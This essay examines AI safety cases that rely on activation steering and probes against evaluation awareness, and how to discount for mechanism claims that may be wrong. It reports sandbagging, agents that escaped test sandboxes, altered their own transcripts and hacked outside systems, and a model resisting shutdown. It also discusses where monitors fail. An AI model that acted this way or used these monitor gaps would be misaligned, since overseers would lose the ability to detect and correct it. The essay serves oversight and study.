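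This is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers knew what the unsteered model did in both settings and could check that steering reproduced it. The result supports steps 2 and 3 together for that model. But the researchers had planted a harmless habit and tied it to a cue they chose. A model that learns to recognise tests during ordinary training may use many small clues, and one direction may not cover them all.

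The main sign that Mythos Preview's belief that it was being tested had weakened was that it mentioned tests less often. That is weak evidence, because the model left most of its awareness unmentioned even in the ordinary audits. Anthropic also chose the steering strength by checking that the model still wrote normally, but the belief may not disappear before the writing breaks down.

A simple model shows what happens if some of the belief remains. Let *q* be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises, *m*<sub>t</sub> its rate of misbehaviour in those, and *m*<sub>u</sub> its rate when it takes a scenario for real. The rate that researchers measure is

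$$r = q\,m_t + (1-q)\,m_u$$

Suppose that *m*<sub>t</sub> is 1 per cent, *m*<sub>u</sub> is 10 per cent and the model recognises 80 per cent of the scenarios. It will then misbehave in 2.8 per cent of them. If steering halves recognition to 40 per cent, the rate rises to 6.4 per cent. The experiment correctly shows that awareness was lowering the measured rate of misbehaviour, but 6.4 per cent is still well below the 10 per cent rate in real use.

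Researchers who knew *q* in both runs could correct for this. Misbehaviour rose by 3.6 points when recognition fell by 40 points, so removing the remaining 40 should add another 3.6 and bring misbehaviour to 10 per cent. But that calculation needs a reliable measure of recognition and assumes that the vector changes nothing else. When two measures of awareness agree only weakly, as they did for Mythos Preview, it is hard to know which value of *q* to use.

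### Would the model behave that way in real use?

The Llama experiment also tested whether evaluation awareness drives sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Developers worry that a model might hide a dangerous ability during a test, and they would like to use steering to reveal it. The researcher moved the activations along the layer-12 direction, from well below its natural value to well above, and measured the model's accuracy on questions that it was sandbagging. Accuracy changed by 1.8 percentage points. The researcher had decided before looking at the results that a change under 5 points would not count, and this one was no larger than 24 random directions of the same length could plausibly produce. Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the wrong way, and random directions changed it by as much.

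So the direction could indicate that a prompt looked like a test without controlling how hard the model tried. However, the steering was weak and hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so stronger steering might have had an effect. The model was also sandbagging because its prompt told it to, and a model following such an instruction may do badly whatever it believes about the situation. The worry is about models that decide to do badly because they think they are being tested.

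If step 3 fails in this way, removing the belief leaves the unwanted behaviour unchanged. Evaluators could run a test with steering, get the same low score as before, and conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model in that position might have behaved better if it had believed less firmly that it was in a test. The rate of bad behaviour under steering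 may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in use, depending on the situation, so it is not a worst case.

Even steering that perfectly suppressed a belief might not reproduce the conditions of real use. One of the Mythos Preview vectors was about whether anyone reviews the model's outputs. Inside Anthropic, automated monitors review some outputs and employees report odd behaviour, so steering the model to ignore possible review may put it in a condition that never occurs in real use.

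### How much weight do the risk reports give it?

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists steering as one of seven measures meant to make its tests more realistic or less dependent on fooling the model. The others include using the real instructions and tools from its coding product, basing scenarios on high-stakes work inside the company, discarding unrealistic messages, and drawing heavily on records of training and early internal use. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations on which its argument depended both with and without steering. It also says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to base a definitive assessment on them alone.

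Most of the evidence would remain even if the steering results were worthless, because Anthropic also argues from how it trains models, the record of earlier models, the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities and the safeguards around it. Records of real use are particularly helpful because they don't depend on making a test look real. But they may miss rare behaviour, and a model can also treat real use as a possible test.

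Anthropic considers eight ways Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe, and for each one it grades how much reassurance comes from the model's lack of inclination to do harm and how much comes from monitoring. One of the eight is sandbagging on safety research, where the model would do slightly poor work across many tasks. For this risk, Anthropic grades the reassurance from monitoring as weak and that from the model's inclinations as strong, and it lists no other substantial protection. Its argument about sandbagging therefore depends heavily on the alignment assessment being right.

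This is also where the assessment is hardest to check. Anthropic had tested its automated auditing method on ten versions of an older Claude model, each instructed to behave strangely in some way. The method found seven and missed three, including a model that quietly underperformed on research, which looks much like ordinary weakness. If the Llama result holds for larger models, suppressing evaluation awareness will not bring out this behaviour either.

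Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6 directly. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught a harmful goal that was active in a wide range of situations, but did not expect it to catch one that appeared only in situations nobody had studied. Overall, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible".

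Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview separately assesses whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Separating these questions limits the damage from a false claim about mechanism, as long as the monitors that should stop an attempt don't depend on the same claim. Anthropic gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability. It described its study of recent models' internals as limited, and as additional reassurance. It again rated the risk as very low, though higher than for previous models.

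Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic had judged Fable 5, released in June, to pose very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents were things models had done in the world, and people could see they were bad without a theory of the models' activations.

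Outside readers can't easily tell how much the steering results contribute to these ratings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low. But he describes Anthropic's judgements of this kind as "a function of vibes", made by collecting a lot of data and then deciding how it feels, though he says most of the resulting decisions are good. Without a record of how much a piece of evidence counted, nobody can work out how far to revise the rating when that evidence fails.

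Anthropic is coming to rely more on reading activations. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks fully to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into words, but Lindsey says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

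That is a sensible limit on their use. The verbaliser has the same weakness as a steering vector, since a fluent description can be wrong about what the model is computing. Errors matter less in monitoring than in a risk report, because someone can read the transcript and dismiss a false alarm. If a company uses the same tool to argue that nothing is wrong, there is no alarm to prompt anyone to check the transcript.

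### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also uses its models' activations for monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system for internal use. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what the agents do, an investigative agent, further automated investigation, and people who respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current traffic, and has people try to evade the monitors.

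If the later layers of review examine only what the probes flag, a probe that responds to the wrong property could let a whole kind of misbehaviour go undetected. Also reviewing a random sample of everything else will eventually reveal these failures. Testing on recorded incidents helps, but a probe can do well on past cases by responding to features that the next incident won't share, as the layer-24 direction did in Llama.

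Internals can play little part when something goes wrong, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running on those agents.

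Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of those it evaluated contained small successful alterations. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

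Henry may be too hopeful in concluding that the model looked unreadable only because nobody had read it. The absence of a word from a report doesn't show that nobody examined the model's internals, and it is unclear how much anyone would have learned by doing so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind researchers, says that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complicated environments. The researchers based their own explanation of why Gemini resisted shutdown on its written reasoning, not on any claim about its activations.

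Companies may have to choose between monitoring a model's written reasoning, which the model can leave out or alter, and monitoring its activations, which researchers can misread. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful may become less effective as AI develops. Monitoring both reasoning and activations gives some protection, as long as the two methods fail for different reasons.

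## How much should a safety case discount for a mechanism that may be wrong?

When a step in a safety case is probably right but rests on an uncertain claim about a mechanism, a reviewer can apply a *discount*, which is a reduction in confidence or an increase in the estimated risk to allow for the chance that the claim is false. This acknowledges the doubt without discarding evidence that is probably good.

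### The formula

When experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they normally mean the chance if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that also allows for the chance that it isn't. If *F* is a failure and *M* means that the mechanism claim is true, then

$$P(F) = P(F\mid M)\,P(M) + P(F\mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)$$

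Here is an example with invented numbers. A company edits a coding model's activations to stop it from deleting customers' files without permission. If the edit works in the way the company believes, the model will still delete files in one task in 1,000. If the edit works only through something peculiar to the company's tests, the model will do so in 5 per cent of customers' tasks. The company is 80 per cent confident in its explanation. The estimated failure rate is then

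$$0.001\times0.8 + 0.05\times0.2 = 0.0008 + 0.01 = 0.0108$$

This is nearly eleven times the 0.001 that the company would report if it assumed its explanation was true. More testing of the same kind can lower only that 0.001. Even if the edit never failed when the explanation was true, the estimate would still be 0.01.

The discount matters most when the claimed risk is small. If the model failed in 4 per cent of tasks even when the explanation was true, the same doubt would raise the estimate only from 4 to 4.2 per cent. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the reported chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the report's argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

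When an argument puts a risk close to zero, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, such doubt could just as easily lower an estimate as raise it.

*M* doesn't require the explanation to be perfectly true. Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the prediction it is used to make. Caloric theory was adequate for showing that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one, but not for calculating how much heat reaches the condenser. A reviewer may therefore discount the same explanation heavily at one step of a safety case and hardly at all at another.

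### What clean tests support

The company may object that its edited model has already passed 3,000 tests without deleting a file. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 clean tests would support the same rate with 99 per cent confidence.

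They attach two conditions: the tests must be drawn from the same mix of tasks as real use, and the checks on the results must catch every failure. If the company's tests met both conditions, the safety case would hardly need a discount, because a model that failed in 5 per cent of tasks would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 tests. After 3,000 clean tests, a 5 per cent failure rate is still possible only because customers' tasks may differ from the tests in a way that matters, and the discount accounts for that uncertainty.

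Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, show how doubt about whether tests are representative limits what testing can achieve. Suppose that clean tests would give 99 per cent confidence in a claim if they were representative, and that an engineer is 99 per cent sure they are. If the engineer cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the tests are unrepresentative, the total doubt is about 2 per cent. More clean tests can remove nearly all of the 1 per cent doubt that remains when the tests are representative, but none of the 1 per cent doubt about whether they are.

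### When nobody knows how bad it could be

The 5 per cent in the example is harder to defend than the 80 per cent. Engineers can argue about whether an explanation is true by looking at experiments, but if it is false they may have no idea what will happen. Bishop and colleagues give a formula for the worst case. Let *y* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the probability that the true rate is higher than that. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with these two numbers is that the system fails at exactly the rate *y* if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The probability of failure is then at most

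$$y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy$$

For the edited coding model, with *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.001, the bound is 0.2008. Almost all of that comes from the doubt, *x*, so improving the claimed rate would hardly change it. To be sure of a failure rate below one in 1,000 by this method, an engineer would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be practical when it rests on prior belief alone.

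The bound falls quickly with representative testing. If an engineer starts with 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 0.0005, the bound is about 0.1. It falls to about 0.004 after ten clean tests and to 0.0009 after a hundred. A system that always fails can't pass even one test, so each clean result rules out more of the worst possibilities. But this depends on the same two conditions. If the company's tests leave out whatever is different about customers' tasks, passing them doesn't rule out a model that fails on those tasks.

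Another way to limit the damage is to work out what would still be true if the main claim were false. Strigini (2025) calls this a backup claim. An engineer might claim a failure rate of one in ten million and add that, even if this is wrong, other facts support one in 10,000. Regulators like to see backup claims, and Strigini thinks they are right to, because the main claim is never certain.

The reviewers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, did something similar in the early 1990s. The station's safety case originally required its computerised protection system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. Reviewers then re-examined the safety case for the whole station and found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system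 without software could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

### How evidence changes the confidence

The 80 per cent should also come from somewhere. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the ways an argument can fail into three:

1. The background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity keeps producing more heat.
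2. People may apply a good theory to the case badly. The designers of an American nuclear bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons from a test in 1954 and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
3. Somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

For the coding model, the company might be 95 per cent confident that models represent the tendency to delete files as a direction in their activations. If they do, it might be 85 per cent confident that it has found the right direction, and 99 per cent confident that the software applying the edit has no serious bug. Multiplying these gives about 80 per cent confidence that all three are true. The numbers are again invented, but in this example the company should spend its time checking the direction, because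 that is the least certain of the three.

Evidence then moves the confidence by Bayes' rule. Imagine that the company starts with even odds on its explanation and predicts that the edit will stop the model from deleting files. If this result has a 90 per cent chance when the explanation is true and a 60 per cent chance when it is false, success raises the company's confidence to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9 + 0.5\times0.6} = 0.6$$

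A successful experiment adds only ten percentage points of confidence because the edit could easily have succeeded for another reason, such as disrupting the model enough to make it cautious about everything. So the company adds matched controls and counts the experiment as a success only if the real edit works and the controls don't. If this lowers the chance of success under a false explanation from 60 to 10 per cent and leaves the chance under a true explanation at 90 per cent, success now gives a confidence of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent.

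| Result | Confidence in the explanation | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment | 50% | 2.55% |
| The edit works, without controls | 60% | 2.06% |
| The edit works and the controls don't | 90% | 0.59% |
| The experiment with controls fails | 10% | 4.51% |

The last row shows how a good test can weaken the company's argument. If the controls work as well as the edit, the company has to lower its confidence to 10 per cent and raise its estimate of the risk. Repeating the experiment without controls would be less likely to weaken that argument, but a second success would probably have the same cause as the first and add little evidence.

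### Two arguments that share a doubt

A company with a doubtful argument often adds a second. For the coding model, it might argue that the edit prevents deletions and that a probe would flag any attempt. If each argument has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. Bloomfield and Littlewood use the same figures to define independence between arguments, but think real arguments are unlikely to be independent.

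Suppose that half of each doubt comes from a single possibility, that the model represents deletion differently in customers' tasks. This has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and if it is, both arguments fail. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each argument has a separate chance of about 5.3 per cent of being wrong, which makes the total 10 per cent. The chance that both fail is

$$0.05 + 0.95\times0.053^2 \approx 0.053$$

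So the joint doubt is about 5 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the shared possibility. A third argument with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied software supported by two arguments, one from testing and the other from a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof shows only that the software meets a wrong specification, and the program that checks the test results may well contain the same mistake. In one plausible example, adding the proof reduced the doubt to a third of its previous level.

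They also found cases in which a second argument that seemed entirely favourable made the claim less believable. In an example with invented numbers, two monitors watch a model that has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. There is also a 10 per cent chance that both monitors share a fault that keeps them silent whatever the model does. A working monitor gives a false alarm in half of all weeks if the model is safe, and misses an unsafe model in 5 per cent of weeks. After one silent week from one monitor, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 2.8 per cent. If the other monitor was also silent that week, the chance rises to 3.4 per cent, because working monitors would seldom both be silent and the second silence therefore makes the shared fault more likely.

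A doubt that affects several parts of a safety case is easy to miss. Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, point out that a tree does not show how one factor can undermine several branches. For example, one mistaken idea about how a model represents things might undermine the branches on steering, probes and the choice of tests.

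In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give different rules for combining independent and overlapping arguments. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and reviewing safety cases. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, together they give 99.5 per cent when their weaknesses are independent. If one argument covers everything the other does, the weaker adds nothing and confidence stays at 95 per cent. Someone who doesn't know how much two arguments overlap should calculate both figures and check whether the difference would change the decision.

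Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest multiplying the combined figure by the reviewer's confidence that the arguments are independent. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result is just under 90 per cent, which is lower than the figure from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because the tests are still good evidence even if the analysis adds nothing.

### Can past cases supply the starting odds?

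A safety case can't base its starting doubt about a mechanism on how often explanations of successful interventions have turned out to be false, because the known cases are not a random sample.

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in more systematic records. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large medical database. The rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100, according to a statistical model, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong for about 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give. These figures are useful as lower limits, because a paper's explanation can be false even when its arithmetic is right and there is no reason to retract it. Any long argument probably has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. For a new claim about a model's internals, allowing only a one-in-1,000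 chance of error would be far too little.

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. American physicists ran a particle collider called RHIC for five years relying on a safety report with a gap in its reasoning. The report argued partly from the Earth's having survived natural collisions in space. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting for this, they still found the risk extremely small. The rate of failed arguments therefore differs from the rate of disasters, so the formula needs both *P*(not *M*) and *P*(*F* | not *M*).

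We can use past experiments to estimate the probability that a false explanation would pass a test, which is the second number in Bayes' rule. Wang and Veitch's edits to randomly chosen attention heads, for example, succeeded about 21 per cent of the time. That figure comes from one small model and one behaviour, but it is still better than a guess.

A company could also keep its own record of how often its explanations hold up. Before each experiment with matched controls, its researchers would write down how confident they were in the explanation, and afterwards they would count how many explanations held up. If only half of the claims they rated at 80 per cent did, they should assign less than 80 per cent to similar claims in future. Precise figures would take years to produce and would cover only claims that could be tested, but those claims would resemble the ones in the company's safety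 cases.

### A procedure for applying the discount

A reviewer should not take a flat 20 per cent off a whole safety case because one mechanism claim is doubtful. Some steps don't depend on it. A practical procedure is:

1. Go through the argument and mark every step that needs the mechanism. One way to check is to imagine a different mechanism that would have produced the same test results, and to ask whether the step still follows.
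2. Group the marked steps that depend on the same claim, so that they fail together in the calculation.
3. For each group, write down what would still be true if the claim were false, and use that to estimate the risk in that case.
4. Estimate the confidence in the claim, preferably as a range, and apply the formula to the marked steps only.
5. Write down which result would restore the confidence and which would reduce it further, before anyone runs the experiment.

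For the coding model, the marked argument might look like this:

| Step | Needs the mechanism? | What would restore confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model deleted no files in 3,000 tests, so it rarely will in similar tasks | No | No discount needed |
| It will rarely delete files in customers' tasks either | Yes | A trial on customers' tasks, with copies of every file |
| A probe will flag any attempt | Yes | The probe catches planted attempts unlike those used to train it |
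| Ordinary software asks the customer before any deletion | No | No discount needed |

The trial in the second row would provide surprisingly strong evidence. If the model completed 60 of the customers' tasks without deleting a file, that result would be unsurprising at a failure rate of one in 1,000 but would have less than a 5 per cent chance at a rate of 5 per cent. The company's confidence would rise from 80 to nearly 99 per cent, and its estimate of the failure rate would fall from 1.08 to 0.16 per cent. The trial would show that the edit works on customers' tasks, which is all this step needs, but it would not show that the explanation is true. It would not help if even one failure were intolerable or if nobody would notice the failures.

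The last row lowers the estimate even more. If the software stops nine out of ten wrong deletions whether or not the explanation is true, the estimate falls by a factor of ten, from 1.08 to 0.108 per cent. Raising confidence in the explanation from 80 to 90 per cent would only reduce it to 0.59 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend this kind of protection for AI. Engineers usually show that critical software meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for behaviour that a model has learned. They can compensate by adding a simpler component, called a guard, that they can understand and check thoroughly. The nine-out-of-ten figure would need evidence too, because customers who get used to clicking "yes" would let more wrong deletions through.

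A safety case that relies on steering against evaluation awareness would need to discount the inference from steered tests to real use, but not the records of ordinary use.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Many engineers distrust this kind of calculation. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods for NASA. Only two came with any empirical assessment, and they found that nine of the twelve gave implausible results in some cases. They quote another writer's warning that decision-makers may trust "superficially plausible nonsense". They want more evidence that such methods work before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

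In one example, a system is safe if its engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. The method under review gave 89.5 per cent confidence in safety when the engineers were 85 per cent sure that the list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent, making the list almost certainly incomplete, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent.

In one example, a method averages the confidence in two supporting claims, one at 95 per cent and one at 50, and gets 72.5. If someone divides the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, since confidence in each smaller claim ought to change when the evidence is divided. But a company seeking approval for its product has an incentive to divide its strongest claims and leave the weakest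 whole, so reviewers should check for this.

These examples show faults in particular ways of combining numbers, not in the discount formula, which follows from the basic rules of probability. However, the formula can't improve the numbers people put into it, and the objection to those numbers is serious.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should estimate confidence only after looking for reasons why the argument might be wrong and checking that each conclusion follows, as in Assurance 2.0. They would reject the argument with the incomplete list of hazards before calculating anything. They also no longer recommend two of their own earlier rules for general use, multiplying the confidence in all the supporting claims and adding up the doubts. Both rules gave very low figures for almost any large argument, whatever its structure.

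Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied those two rules to part of a safety case about whether an AI system would help people carry out cyberattacks. Although this fragment had only seven parts, 95 per cent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, which they thought would be very hard to achieve.

The newer rules do not always help. Part of the case that Barrett and colleagues studied relied on the company detecting a new kind of attack within a day, revising its safety case within another five days, and taking the system offline within one more day. They estimated the chances of success at 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and concluded that multiplying these estimates is correct, because every stage has to succeed and each estimate assumes that the earlier stages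 have. The result, about 22 per cent, is low because the plan is weak, whereas some other low figures are a fault of the method.

Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to get good estimates but thought that trying improved the safety case. To make the estimates reproducible, they had language models act as a panel of experts. However, agreement among the models may be weak evidence that an estimate is right, since they learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes.

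People who review safety cases for a living are not very enthusiastic about expressing confidence as a number either. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a survey by Diemert, Shortt and Weber in which some doubted that a careful judgement could be "reduced to a number". Verbal estimates can be ambiguous, however. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials described its prospects as a "fair chance", which different people understood differently. But numbers can also mislead. Managers at NASA relied on figures that made the space shuttle *Challenger* look much safer than it was, although their engineers had explained why they were worried.

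*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice, have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement. That is right, but they shouldn't claim more precision than they have. In the coding example, the company might admit that its confidence could reasonably be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent, and the failure rate under a false explanation anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. The estimate would then range from about 0.2 to 8 per cent.

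A forty-fold range can still settle some decisions. If the company has promised its customers a failure rate below one in 1,000, the whole range is too high. If it is testing the model on files that nobody needs and would accept a failure rate of 10 per cent, the whole range is low enough. Better numbers matter only when the acceptable rate falls inside the range, and the calculation shows which of the two inputs to work on.

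Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own method. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take a report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the correct figure is one in a million still raises the estimate to about one in ten million. Even someone who strongly distrusts such calculations therefore has reason to adjust the figure, though by less.

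*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a different criticism, that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on evidence from a finished model about to be released. In other industries, engineers identify hazards from the start of the design and record how they removed or reduced each one. Airliners are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues accept both quantitative and qualitative arguments, but they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

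Their criticism also suggests that a discount is more useful early in development, when a company that flags a doubtful mechanism claim still has time to add a guard, run a trial or find an argument that doesn't depend on the claim. If the company first calculates the discount shortly before release, it may have to choose between accepting the higher risk and delaying the product, and it will be under pressure to justify changing 80 per cent to 99.
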